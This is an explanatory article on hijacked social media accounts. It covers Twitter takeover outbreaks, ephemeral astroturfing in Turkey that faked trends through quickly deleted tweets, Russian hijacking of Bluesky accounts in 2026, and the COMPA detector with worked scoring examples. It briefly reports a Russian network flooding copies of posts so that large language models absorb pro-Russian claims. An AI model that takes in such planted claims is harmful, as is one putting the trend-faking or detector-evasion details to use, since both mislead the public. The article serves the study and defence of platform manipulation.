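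In 35% of outbreaks, hijackers used more than 100 purpose-built fake accounts to help start the spread. A quarter of these accounts tweeted within the first 24 hours, and the others joined later, perhaps to restart the spread. It is unknown how the remaining 65% of outbreaks began, though the researchers suggest criminals may have bought a few stolen accounts and then targeted the owners' friends.

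### Could Twitter have stopped the outbreaks?

Takeovers spread slowly for an internet attack because each new victim had to click on something. Only 30% of victims posted their first spam within a day of an outbreak's first tweet. By comparison, 44% of people who took part in a meme joined within its first day, as did 65% of fraudulent accounts in a spam campaign, which an operator can activate all at once. The median outbreak lasted nine days. Thomas and colleagues conclude that Twitter could have spared 70% of victims by stopping each outbreak within 24 hours.

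Deletions might also have helped Twitter notice the hijackings in time. Spam tweets that were deleted from hijacked accounts stayed up for a median of less than an hour, compared with five days for deleted tweets about a meme. A sudden wave of quick deletions of the same message by the first victims could therefore alert Twitter before more people are affected.

The 70% is best read as an upper limit. It depends on Twitter recognising an outbreak from its first day of tweets, whereas the study looked up deletions and suspensions at least a month later. The study also dates each takeover from the first spam tweet, although the hijacker may have stolen the password days earlier. If a password was stolen on the first day but not used until the fifth, blocking the phishing link on the second day wouldn't help that victim unless Twitter also found the account and reset its password.

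### How hijackers made money

Three kinds of scheme accounted for 68% of the victims and 69% of the spam tweets:

| What the spam promised | Outbreaks | Victims | Spam tweets | How hijackers mostly posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 221 | 4.8 million | 11.6 million | 98% through Twitter's own site and apps |
| More followers or retweets | 779 | 3.7 million | 42.1 million | 88% through outside apps |
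| Money for filling in surveys | 1 | 1.0 million | 2.5 million | Through the website |

The weight-loss spam led to shops that sold supplements such as garcinia and green coffee, and hijackers earned money when visitors bought something. The largest of these outbreaks used 1.1 million accounts and nearly 70,000 web addresses over 23 days. The study didn't test for automation, but nobody could plausibly have run one that large by hand. The survey spam, which also relied on stolen passwords, led to at least one site that charged people $74 to enrol before they could earn anything.

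Follower schemes worked differently because they sold victims' accounts as followers. One site sold 20,000 followers for $40 and supplied them from the accounts of people who had installed its app. Another, PlusFollower, required free members to follow all the paying ones and send a promotional tweet as often as every four hours, which also recruited new members. This explains why follower schemes produced about 11 spam tweets per victim in the data, while the other two produced only two or three. Many of the advertisements were in Turkish or Indonesian, and speakers of those languages were also over-represented among victims generally.

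Thomas and colleagues count even willing members of follower schemes as compromised, because members could not control what their accounts then posted or whom they followed. Excluding these schemes would reduce the total from 13.9 million victims to about 10.2 million. Members' accounts are also among the clearest cases of compromised accounts used as social bots, because an app posted and followed others on a schedule while the owner kept using the account.

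The frauds that UK police describe today depend more on the owner's friendships. Muncaster reports that hijackers commonly pose as the owner, claim to be in trouble and ask friends or relatives for money. Others sell nonexistent tickets to sold-out concerts. These frauds need fewer accounts than a diet-pill campaign, and a person can run them by hand.

### What happened to the victims

The 2014 study found that 21% of victims had posted nothing since their last spam tweet when the researchers checked two months after data collection ended. Later papers often cite this as the share of victims who abandoned Twitter, but some of these people may have kept reading without posting. For someone hijacked in October 2013, "never tweeted again" covers only about two months. The paper's summary describes these people as having lost access to their accounts, which the data don't show either.

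After the takeover, 40% of victims tweeted fewer than five times, compared with 7% of random users. Thomas and colleagues suggest that some victims didn't understand how to recover their accounts or had no working email address or phone number on file, and that others were frustrated or embarrassed.

Some victims may have stopped using their accounts before the takeover. Such an account would fall silent again once the spam ended, and the study would count its owner as someone who never came back. There may have been many such accounts, because victims were already less active than other users. Comparing each victim's activity in the months before and after the takeover would have helped separate these owners from those who left afterwards.

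The loss of followers also has two possible explanations. Friends may have unfollowed victims because of the spam. But members of follower schemes had gained some of their followers from other members' accounts, and they would have lost those followers when the other members left the scheme and cleaned up the list of people they followed.

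## How do propaganda and trend-manipulation campaigns use hijacked accounts?

Operators who want to influence public opinion can use hijacked accounts without getting anyone to click on a link, which ordinary spam requires. In Turkey, operators used more than 100,000 Twitter accounts, many of them apparently stolen, to push slogans and advertisements onto the list of trending topics, then deleted the posts within minutes. In 2026, a Russian operation used hijacked Bluesky accounts to post fake news reports under the names of journalists, professors and other real people.

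### How to fake a trend

Twitter's trends list showed the words and hashtags that were suddenly popular in a country or worldwide. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, updated 2021) describes how operators in Turkey got keywords onto this list on request. "Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support, and these attacks were ephemeral because the operators deleted the posts they used to fake it.

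Twitter refreshed the list every five minutes on the basis of recent tweets, but didn't check whether those tweets still existed. An operator could therefore make hundreds of accounts post a keyword, delete everything, and still see the keyword trend. The study defines an attack by five conditions:

1. Many posts contain the keyword.
2. They all go up within a short time of one another.
3. Each one combines the keyword with ready-made or computer-generated text that gets past the spam filters.
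4. They all disappear within a short time of one another.
5. Each one disappears soon after it went up.

The first three conditions apply to any astroturfing, and the last two made this kind hard to see. The definition doesn't specify numbers, but in most of the Turkish attacks the posts went up within a few minutes of one another and were gone within ten minutes. The filler text was random dictionary entries, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel" in translation. Elmas and colleagues call tweets made of such text "lexicon tweets".

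Deleting the posts helped the operators in several ways. A customer who had paid for a trend could click on it, find no gibberish, and be the first to post under it. Other users couldn't report tweets that no longer existed. The owner of a hijacked account who opened Twitter an hour later would see nothing unusual.

To learn where the accounts came from, the researchers created one of their own and signed it up for a free-follower scheme that collected users' passwords. They chose this scheme because it advertised itself through fake trends. Their account soon began posting and deleting keywords that were about to trend, and did so 563 times in six months. This is the most direct evidence in the study, because the researchers knew who owned the account and how the operators had got in.

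The tweets came through Twitter's official apps, so Twitter couldn't stop the attacks by blocking one outside program. The researchers never saw the operators' software, but it seems very unlikely that people logged in to hundreds of accounts by hand and tweeted from all of them within a few minutes. The hijacked accounts were therefore almost certainly compromised bots, and many were under shared control.

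### Finding posts that no longer existed

The researchers found a record of deleted tweets in the Internet Archive's collection of 1% of all Twitter activity, which included the time of each deletion. Twitter confirmed to them that the tweets were deleted from the accounts themselves, not removed by Twitter.

The researchers first examined 2,010 trends by hand, one for each day they sampled, and found 182 that lexicon tweets had started, the earliest in June 2015. After labelling another 4,255 trends, they decided to count a trend as attacked if the sample contained at least four deleted lexicon tweets with the keyword and more than 45% of all lexicon tweets with that keyword had been deleted. Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to roughly 400 on Twitter.

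The rule had a precision of 100% and a recall of 98.9% on trends from February 2019 onwards, which the researchers had set aside for testing. These figures are believable because very few people tweet a string of unrelated infinitives and then delete it. But the figures measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, and an operator who used fewer accounts or wrote better filler text could have escaped both the labels and the rule.

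Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule found 19,485 different keywords. Some trended on more than one day, which brought the total to 32,895 fake trends. The lexicon tweets behind these trends were posted by 108,682 accounts.

### How much of the trends list was fake?

The archive didn't show when a keyword entered the list or how high it climbed. The researchers therefore collected Twitter's top 50 trends every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019. These are the average daily shares of keywords that operators had attacked:

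| List | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Worldwide | 13.7% | 19.7% |

The worldwide figures refer to Turkish keywords that also reached the global trends list. The researchers looked for the same pattern in other countries' trends and found no reliable cases.

The 47.5% figure for Turkey covers eleven weeks, the first of which included a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. The paper's introduction gives the figure directly after saying that the attacks began in 2015, which makes it look like a four-year average. The share of fake trends in the top five peaked at 68.4% four days before the vote. Over the whole period from 2015, known fakes made up 6.6% of the top 50. That is certainly too low as a measure of what people saw, because the 1% sample missed some attacks and the operators aimed for the top places, but it is still a reason not to apply the 47.5%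 to earlier years.

The attacks usually created a trend from nothing. In 71% of the 1,650 cases from the summer of 2019, the operators had deleted all their tweets by the time the keyword appeared on the trends list. Attacked keywords typically reached the list about five minutes after the first burst of tweets, while other keywords took a median of 63 minutes. Attacked keywords also stayed on the list longer, for a median of 105 minutes compared with 60 for other top-ten trends. Real users may account for some of the extra time, since they often began to discuss a keyword after seeing it on the list.

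Twitter may have recognised some of the activity as suspicious. The tweet counts it published for trends tended to be lower for fake trends than for real ones, even though the sample contained more undeleted tweets about the fake ones. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter excluded some bot-like accounts from these counts. If so, it doesn't seem to have applied the same filter when it chose the trends.

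### Who ordered the trends?

The researchers sorted all 6,566 keywords from 2019 by what they promoted:

| Purpose | Keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit advertising | 2,131 | Betting sites, follower schemes, illegal football streams |
| Demands on the government | 1,219 | Jobs for food engineers, pardons for prisoners |
| Party politics | 802 | Slogans for or against parties and candidates |
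| Religious cults | 592 | Calls to release an imprisoned leader |
| Boycotts | 92 | Campaigns against shops |
| Everything else | 1,730 | Television shows, people's names, random slogans |

Only about 12% of the keywords concerned party politics, so propaganda was a fairly small part of this business. Of these, 348 supported the governing party, the AKP, another 124 attacked the opposition, and 118 supported the main opposition party and its candidates. One group of 4,845 accounts pushed 80 slogans for each of the two parties. This suggests that the operators sold trends to anyone who paid, and Turkish journalists who interviewed some of the sellers reported the same.

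The accounts only got a customer's keyword onto the trends list. About 147,000 users tweeted about the fake trends and left their tweets up, and only 817 of them had also posted lexicon tweets. The rest were customers and their supporters, or members of the public who had come across the trend.

On 3 September 2018 operators pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto the trends list, and it set off a national controversy. Many of the angry tweets were no doubt sincere, but the operators had deleted the first ones, which hid how the hashtag had started. Several academic papers later analysed it as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.

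### Were these accounts really hijacked?

Elmas and colleagues read the profiles and recent tweets of 1,031 accounts that had taken part in attacks and were still active in March 2019. They called 304 inactive. These had been dormant for years or showed no lasting tweets, although they were still posting and deleting lexicon tweets. Another 157 had timelines that contained only retweets. The largest group, 486 accounts, appeared to belong to people who wrote original, grammatical tweets and held conversations. The remaining 84 fitted none of these descriptions.

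The study concludes that most, if not all, of the 486 accounts were probably compromised. Its best argument is that the deleted tweets contradicted the owners' politics. In tweets that were not deleted, 104 of the users had adopted an opposition candidate's slogan, "Everything will be great". Yet in deleted tweets, 43 of those 104 had apparently declared their love for President Erdoğan, and 19 had posted a hashtag associating the opposition with terrorists. A change of political views is unlikely to explain tweets that were deleted after about ten minutes.

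The researchers also contacted 13 owners whose accounts looked compromised and confirmed in each case that an attacker had partial control. Some owners had not known. Others knew but either felt helpless or thought it mattered little because the operators only used the account to promote trends and quickly deleted the tweets.

The study confirmed 13 hijackings, besides the one the researchers had arranged themselves, and found contradictory politics in a few dozen more accounts. The researchers inferred that the rest of the 486 were hijacked because someone was writing normal tweets between the gibberish. That is reasonable, since a bot operator had little reason to write those tweets, but some of the owners may have knowingly joined a follower scheme.

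The inactive accounts may have been stolen after real people abandoned them, or operators may have created them. Another part of the study offers limited evidence on this question. The researchers grouped accounts that had repeatedly joined the same attacks, and found that two groups stopped attacking in February 2019, perhaps because Twitter had logged the operators out. In one group, every account that still existed in July 2020 had stopped tweeting when the attacks ended. In the other, about half of the surviving accounts had stopped then, while the rest continued. The accounts that continued were presumably still used by their owners, whereas the silent ones had either been created for the operators' use or been abandoned long before. Most accounts in the fully silent group dated from 2012 to 2014 but didn't join an attack until January 2019, so the operators may have bought or hijacked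 a batch of old accounts.

The share of hijacked accounts among all 108,682 was probably lower than the 47% of sampled accounts that appeared to be human. The sample included only accounts that had survived until March 2019, and by then Twitter had probably caught more of the purpose-built accounts than of the hijacked ones. Tens of thousands of the accounts could still have been hijacked.

*The Role of Compromised Accounts in Social Media Manipulation* (Elmas, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the Turkish study, also examined accounts that supplied retweets bought on the black market. Elmas inferred that these accounts were compromised from their anomalous behaviour or from their owners' statements that they had been hacked. The thesis also describes a method for finding accounts that changed identity but kept their followers, which flagged more than 100,000 accounts. These were more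 likely to change identity after a period of inactivity and after their old tweets had been deleted. Elmas calls them only "potentially compromised", since their owners may have sold them.

### What did Twitter do about it?

On 12 June 2020 Twitter announced that it had suspended 7,340 fake and compromised accounts in a single centralised network in Turkey. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory linked the network to the youth wing of the AKP. Their report discussed astroturfing to press the government for policy changes, but not the fake trends.

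Elmas and colleagues compared the suspended accounts with their own data and found 77 that had posted lexicon tweets. Only five of these appeared to support the government. Eight openly opposed it, 25 behaved like bots, and the others seemed to have no political interests. This fits Twitter's statement that the network included hijacked accounts of people who didn't support the government.

Elmas and colleagues think that many more of the 7,340 accounts had pushed fake trends but that the 1% sample missed them. The sample seems unlikely to have missed accounts that pushed trends regularly. If an account posted 563 lexicon tweets, as the researchers' own account did, the chance that a random 1% sample would miss all of them is 0.99⁵⁶³, or about 0.35%. The other suspended accounts had probably pushed trends only occasionally or not at all, unless they began after September 2019, when the archive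 data ended. So the removal doesn't seem to have hurt the trend sellers much.

The researchers had told Twitter about the weakness in July 2019, and Twitter acknowledged that the attacks existed. When they wrote again in June 2020, Twitter replied that it would forward the information to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021. In 2022, Elmas called them ongoing and ran a Twitter bot that detected them in real time and alerted the public.

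There is no public record of a fix since then, and outsiders can no longer easily check for one because X has restricted access to the data they would need. A fairly simple fix would be for the algorithm to subtract deleted tweets before choosing trends, much as Reddit ranks threads by their current votes. Operators would then have to leave their tweets up until the keyword trended, and some account owners would notice them.

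### The Bluesky hijackings of 2026

The people who took over accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X with about 42 million users, apparently wanted their victims' names and followers, which the Turkish operators had no use for. *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda*, a New York Times report from May 2026 republished by The Star, describes one victim, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posted. In April, a video made to look like a news report appeared on the professor's account. It blamed a shortage of police officers in France on French support for Ukraine. The professor learned of the video from the Times and deleted it.

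Hijacked Bluesky accounts posted political propaganda in waves from April until at least late May. One account, belonging to a political reporter at *The Baltimore Banner*, posted a video claiming that the *New York Post* had linked Ukraine to a man accused of trying to assassinate President Trump. Bluesky suspended the account while the reporter was on holiday. A Hollywood filmmaker's account posted a video altered with AI to make a Canadian police official seem to criticise France's president. Bluesky removed as many as a couple of thousand of the posts.

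Nobody has published a full count of the hijacked accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, had personally tracked a couple of hundred and thought the real number was far higher, according to *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News. Bluesky said in the same report that it had removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed influence activity so far that year. That total covers all kinds of accounts and campaigns, so it doesn't show how many accounts were hijacked.

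Clemson's researchers attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, European and British sanctions, and to an operation known as Matryoshka, Operation Overload or Storm-1679. Britain's Foreign Office says the Kremlin has ordered and funded the company's interference operations. The fake reports closely resemble Matryoshka's earlier work, which makes the attribution plausible, but the two news articles don't give the technical evidence. The company didn't answer the *New York Times*'s request for comment.

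Bluesky's safety team said that nobody had broken into the company's own systems. It thought the intruders had probably used passwords leaked from other sites, and said that most of the accounts were "older and dormant", though some were active. Press coverage, by contrast, described the victims as influential people, and Linvill thought the operation seemed more targeted than usual. Both descriptions could be accurate, because many journalists and academics opened Bluesky accounts and then hardly used them. Even an unselected batch of old accounts with leaked passwords would therefore include some well-known names. Reporters were also more likely to hear about a hijacked colleague than a hijacked stranger. Finding out whether the operators chose their victims would require comparing the full list of hijacked accounts with other accounts whose passwords had leaked.

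The accounts were certainly compromised, but we can't say that they were social bots, because we don't know whether software did the posting. Similar posts from hundreds of accounts suggest that it did. But a couple of thousand posts over about eight weeks is fewer than 40 a day, which a small team could manage by hand, and the British government alone has sanctioned 49 people who worked for the Social Design Agency.

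### From copied identities to stolen accounts

Matryoshka had been using other people's names on Bluesky for more than a year by then. *Operation Overload*, a Clemson report (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), describes how it impersonated moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, in January and February 2025. Many people active on X had not yet joined Bluesky, so the operators could create accounts in their names with no real account there to compare them with. The fake accounts promoted the German right's agenda around the time of the federal election. Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026) also mentions influence operations that impersonated journalists and researchers.

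Bluesky could delete Operation Overload's accounts outright because they were clones, whereas deleting the accounts hijacked in 2026 would have punished their owners. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks disinformation, found that Bluesky had removed more than 90% of the operation's posts in the report's sample from the second quarter of 2025.

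The operation has used several kinds of account:

| When | Where | Kind of account | Known to be automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | X | Probably hijacked, used to spread the operation's content | Yes |
| January and February 2025 | Bluesky | New accounts that copied real people | Not known |
| April to June 2025 | X, Bluesky and TikTok | Various, including accounts that posed as news staff | Reposts on X probably were, but ISD detected no bots on Bluesky |
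| From April 2026 | Bluesky | Hijacked accounts of real people | Not known |

Quick removals may have driven the operators from cloning to hijacking. The order of events fits, and Joseph Bodnar of ISD told AFP that hacking into accounts was "a logical next step". But the operators may also have switched simply because they obtained a list of working passwords.

Matryoshka remained active after the spring of 2026. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) identified 269 Matryoshka posts over a 21-day period before Germany's state and municipal elections in September 2026. Lautman's *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported 16 videos altered so that American celebrities seemed to tell people not to vote for Democrats. It is unclear whether hijacked accounts spread any of this material.

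### Was hijacking a new tactic?

The *New York Times* wrote that hacking into real accounts "appeared to be a novel strategy" for Russian operators. Bluesky's safety team disagreed, saying such actors had used the tactic elsewhere "for years" and that only its appearance on Bluesky was new.

Other cases support Bluesky's claim. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), from the security company Recorded Future, describes bots that promoted the same operation's content from accounts the company judged "likely hijacked". Those accounts also posted about cryptocurrency, so the operation may have rented them from someone with other customers. Recorded Future had seen the same practice in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger. Linvill also told AFP that hostile actors had often used stolen accounts. In 2020, Twitter found hijacked accounts in the Turkish network.

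Hijacking accounts was an old tactic, but using it to borrow the credibility of so many real people seems to have been new for Matryoshka. A report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, says that on X, from September 2023, one set of accounts published fake content and a second set shared it in replies to news organisations, public figures and fact-checkers. It makes little difference who owns an account that only passes on such posts. Bodnar told the *New York Times* that the hijacked accounts usually seen on X were "random, obscure accounts with crazy avatars". On Bluesky, the operators hijacked the accounts of people with professional reputations and made the fake reports appear to come from them. Linvill said he had never seen Russia use hacked accounts on this scale.

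### Did hijacked accounts reach or persuade more people?

Bluesky says the hijacked accounts' posts averaged 50 views before it took them down. If there were 2,000 posts, they received about 100,000 views in total, on a platform with 42 million users. A few posts could have been much more popular than average, but the reports don't mention any.

That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that hijacking failed to help, because there is no good comparison. The closest is ISD's finding that the operation's Bluesky posts averaged less than one like each in the second quarter of 2025. But a post can easily get fifty views and no likes, and Bluesky may have removed posts faster in one period than in the other. A fair test would compare views of the same video on hijacked accounts, clones and new accounts over the same number of hours.

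There is indirect evidence that a hijacked account's existing followers may help a campaign reach more people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes batches of AI-generated posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was one of the main causes. Twitter spam in 2010 also got more clicks when the accounts posting it had more followers. But if an account has been dormant for two years, its followers may be inactive too, and its posts may reach few people despite a high follower count.

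In Turkey, the hijacked accounts clearly helped to put keywords in front of a large audience, since the top trends appeared on Twitter's main page and the country had 11.8 million active users. The accounts' own followers added almost nothing to that audience. Operators needed accounts that Twitter would count and not suspend, and real people's accounts may have met that need. Of the accounts used in attacks in 2019, 72% were still on Twitter in July 2020. But the study doesn't compare the survival of hijacked and purpose-built accounts, and deleting the tweets quickly would have helped to protect both.

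Elmas and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much the fake trends influenced people. Turkish news organisations reported some of the slogans as grassroots movements, and one that accused the opposition of stealing votes in Istanbul drew 352 entries on Ekşi Sözlük, a popular discussion site. But pro-government groups had also promoted that slogan openly, and the AKP's candidate adopted it, so nobody can tell how much attention it would have received without the hijacked accounts.

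Some operations don't need established accounts. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) reports that another Russian network, Portal Kombat, began registering new accounts in November 2026 on independent servers connected to Bluesky's network. It aims to spread thousands of copies of the same post so that large language models absorb pro-Russian claims. A journalist's name and followers add little for that purpose, and new accounts are easier to get than hijacked ones.

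Matryoshka may not depend on readers of its posts either. Researchers think its operators want fact-checkers to debunk its claims, which spreads them further. Recorded Future cites a count of 250 fact-checking articles that mentioned the campaign's fakes by mid-2024. Linvill considers its videos claiming that the US Agency for International Development had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine one of Russia's most successful disinformation operations. Millions of people saw those posts, but he does not link that success to hijacked accounts.

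Bodnar calls Matryoshka "a perception hack" that works mainly through its reputation for being influential. On that view, stealing a reporter's account could be worthwhile even if only 50 people see the video, because other reporters will write about the theft. The coverage in May 2026 almost certainly reached more people than the posts did. Those readers learned that the reports were fake and that Russia was probably behind them. This may have made them think Russian propaganda is more powerful, but it is unlikely to have turned them against Ukraine. None of these studies or news reports measured whether anyone's opinion changed.

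## How does a behavioural profile reveal a takeover?

An account's owner tends to post from the same phone, at similar hours, and to mention the same few friends. An intruder has different habits, so a takeover should show up as a sudden change in the account's posts. The program COMPA, described in its paper as the first detector designed for compromised accounts, looks for that change. It builds a behavioural profile, a statistical summary of the account's past posts, and gives each new post an anomaly score, which measures how far the post departs from the profile.

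*COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) describes the method and uses it to find spam campaigns that run through many accounts at once. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), an extended version by the same team, also tests it on single prominent accounts, including the Associated Press account that hijackers used to announce explosions at the White House.

### What goes into a profile

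Detectors for purpose-built bots mostly look for sameness, such as an account that always posts at the same minute of the hour. COMPA compares an account with its own past, so a post at 4 a.m. is suspicious only if the owner doesn't normally post then. It ignores blacklists of dangerous links and words typical of spam. It records seven features of each post:

| Feature | What COMPA records |
|---|---|
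| Hour | The hour of the day |
| Posting app | The program that sent the post, such as Twitter's website or its iPhone app |
| Language | A guess based on short sequences of letters, which is unreliable for very short posts |
| Topic | Hashtags only |
| Link domains | The site a link leads to, without the rest of the address |
| People addressed | Users whom the post mentions on Twitter, or whose wall it appears on in Facebook |
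| Proximity | Whether the recipient belongs to the same Facebook network, such as a city or a school |

Twitter had no equivalent of Facebook's networks, so COMPA used only the other six features there. Changes to the profile picture or the list of friends might also have been useful, but the platforms didn't give researchers a history of them.

For each Twitter account, COMPA downloaded the latest 400 tweets or the last three days' tweets, whichever gave more. It built no profile for an account with fewer than ten posts, because so few posts rarely cover the ways a person uses an account. False positives became less likely as the history grew. Egele and colleagues add that nearly empty accounts pose little threat, since they contribute little to a large campaign. That argument is reasonable for mass spam but less convincing when an intruder wants the name on the account, as the operators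 on Bluesky apparently did in 2026.

### Scoring the features that every post has

Every post has an hour, an app and a language, and on Facebook a proximity value. The papers call these features mandatory. For each one, COMPA counts how often each value has appeared. Suppose an account has N past posts with k different values of a feature, and the new post's value has appeared c times before. The score is

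- 1 if the value has never appeared (c = 0),
- 0 if it has appeared at least as often as the average value (c ≥ N/k),
- 1 − c/N if it has appeared less often than that.

The papers give the example of a user with 21 posts, 12 in English and 9 in German, so the average count per language is 21/2 = 10.5.

| Language of the new post | Earlier posts | Comparison with 10.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | Above | 0 |
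| German | 9 | Below | 1 − 9/21 ≈ 0.57 |
| Russian | 0 | Never used | 1 |

(The papers give 0.58 for German because they round 9/21 down to 0.42.)

Both papers instead print the average as the sum of the counts divided by N, which must be a mistake. Each post adds one to the counts, so their sum is N and the printed formula always gives 1. German would then score 0, like English. The worked example only makes sense if the sum is divided by the number of different values, as above.

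Even with that correction, a post in one language can change the score of another. If the same user writes a single post in French, the counts become 12, 9 and 1, and the average falls to 22/3, or about 7.3. German is now above the average, so its score drops from 0.57 to 0, even though the user has written no more German.

Someone who usually posts at 8.55 shouldn't look suspicious for posting at 9.05, so COMPA replaces each hour's post count with the average of the counts for that hour and the hours on either side of it.

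### Scoring links, mentions and hashtags

Many posts contain no link, mention or hashtag, so the papers call these features optional and score them differently. A value the account has used before scores 0. A new value scores the share of past posts that had no value of that kind. If 90 of an account's 100 posts had no link, a link to a new site scores 0.9, but if only 10 had no link, it scores 0.1. The idea is that someone who rarely posts links is unlikely to start with an unfamiliar site, while someone who posts them often will regularly link to new ones.

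This works badly for accounts that link in every post, but only to one site. A newspaper that always links to its own site has no posts without links, so a link to a phishing page would score 0. A value also counts as normal once it has appeared a single time. If COMPA has already added an intruder's first spam post to the profile, a second link to the same shop also scores 0.

It is unclear how COMPA treats a missing link. Under the published rule, a missing link always scores 0. If the account has posted without links before, "no link" is a familiar value and scores 0. If it never has, the score is the share of past posts without a link, which is also 0. Yet according to the papers, the model considers how often a user posts links, and the 2015 version lists missing links among the signs that exposed several hijackers. Perhaps the software used an unpublished rule, or perhaps the researchers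 noticed the missing links themselves when they read the posts. A detector rebuilt from the published rule would not register that a user had stopped posting links.

### Adding up the scores

Some changes are better evidence of a takeover than others, so COMPA multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the post "violates" the profile. To find the weights for Twitter, the researchers labelled 5,142 legitimate and 94 malicious posts and used them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of examples.

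Here is how the sum works for an invented account with 200 past posts, when an intruder uses it to advertise diet pills at 11.20 p.m.:

| Feature | The owner's past posts | The new post | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting app | 160 from the iPhone app, 40 from the website | An app the owner has never used | 1 | 3.3 | 3.30 |
| People addressed | 120 mention nobody | Mentions a stranger | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
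| Link domain | 100 have no link | Links to a new site | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Hour | 2 at 10–11 p.m., 1 at 11–12, none at 12–1 | 11.20 p.m. | 0.995 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Language | All in English | English | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Topic | None has a hashtag | Has a hashtag | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| **Total** | | | | | **5.89** |

For the hour, COMPA averages the counts 2, 1 and 0 to get 1. This is well below the average hourly count, which is at least 200/24, or about 8, so the score is 1 − 1/200 = 0.995.

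The highest possible total is 7.51, so this post looks very suspicious. More than half of its score comes from the app. If the intruder had sent the same advertisement from Twitter's iPhone app, the total would have been only 2.59. An innocent post by the owner from the website, with nothing else unusual about it, would score slightly more. The website accounts for 40 of the 200 posts, below the average of 100 for the two apps, so its score is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.64. No threshold could flag the advertisement sent from the iPhone app without also flagging the innocent post. The papers don't give a numerical threshold for a single post, but the weights alone show how much COMPA depends on the app.

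That dependence made sense in 2011, when the team collected its Twitter data. Most of the accounts COMPA flagged belonged to free-follower schemes, which posted through outside apps. The feature would often have helped less against the diet-pill campaigns of 2013, which used Twitter's own site and apps.

The labels may also have inflated the app's weight. To decide which accounts were compromised, the researchers read each account's posts, followed the links and opened the web page that each app's developer had listed. If that page was malicious, they counted the account as compromised. The app therefore helped decide some of the labels that it was then found to predict well. The researchers also looked for abrupt changes of subject, such as a switch from personal news to offers of free gadgets. Yet topic received the lowest weight, probably because COMPA recognises a topic only if the post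 has a hashtag.

With only 94 malicious examples, the weights could easily have been due to chance. To check this, the researchers retrained the classifier on random subsets containing between 25% and 99% of the examples, 25 times for each size. The weights varied a lot across the small subsets and little across the large ones. The stability across large subsets is only limited evidence that the weights are reliable, because two subsets that each contain 99% of the same posts are almost identical and would produce similar weights even if the original 94 examples were unusual.

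The weights for Facebook were quite different:

| Feature | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Posting app | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| People addressed | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| Link domain | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Hour | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Language | 0.58 | No effect |
| Topic | 0.39 | Left out |
| Proximity | Not available | 0.08 |

On Facebook, the app and the link domain carried nearly all the weight. These weights come from far fewer examples. The papers give the total as 279 posts, but the 181 legitimate and 122 malicious posts they list add up to 303. Weights learned on one platform also may not suit another.

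### The false report from the Associated Press

On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". Hijackers had taken over the news agency's main account and its AP Mobile account. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), the hijacking followed attempts to phish the agency's corporate network.

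The main account had 1.9 million followers, according to Reason's *Hacked AP Twitter Feed Causes Brief Stock Market Slump* (2013), and more than 3,000 users shared the message. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1%, then quickly recovered. By 1.45 p.m. it was more than 120 points above the previous day's close, according to WYSU (2013). The extended COMPA paper cites an estimate that the fall in the wider S&P 500 index briefly wiped out $136 billion.

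AP's White House correspondent, Julie Pace, posted a correction from a personal account. The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked* reports that the same hackers had taken over the accounts of two CBS programmes, *60 Minutes* and *48 Hours*, the day before.

Automated trading programs helped cause the fall in share prices by reacting to the tweet within seconds. But the hijackers posted the tweet through Twitter's website, and nothing suggests that they used a program to do it, so the compromised account was not a bot.

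Many earlier detectors would have missed the message. It contained no link to check against a blacklist, and the hijackers had no other accounts posting the same text. A detector that looked at the account's age, followers or profile would have found a long-established news agency. That left only AP's normal way of posting to compare the message with.

### Four hijackings

Egele and colleagues ran COMPA on this tweet and on three other hijackings of well-known Twitter accounts. It flagged all four:

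| Account | False message | What departed from the profile | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News Politics, July 2011 | President Obama's assassination | Twitter's website, a night-time post, no link, many hashtags and mentions | Language |
| Associated Press, April 2013 | Explosions at the White House | Twitter's website instead of the usual SocialFlow app, no link | Hour, language |
| Skype, January 2014 | A warning against using Microsoft's email | All the other features, though the paper gives no details | Hour, language |
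| Yahoo News, August 2014 | An Ebola outbreak in Atlanta | Twitter's website instead of the usual TweetDeck app, no link or mention | Not listed |

The Skype case is a good argument for automatic detection. The hijackers posted on New Year's Day, when presumably few staff were at work, and other users retweeted the message more than 8,000 times before Skype removed it. The paper puts the time to removal at more than two hours in one place and over a day in another.

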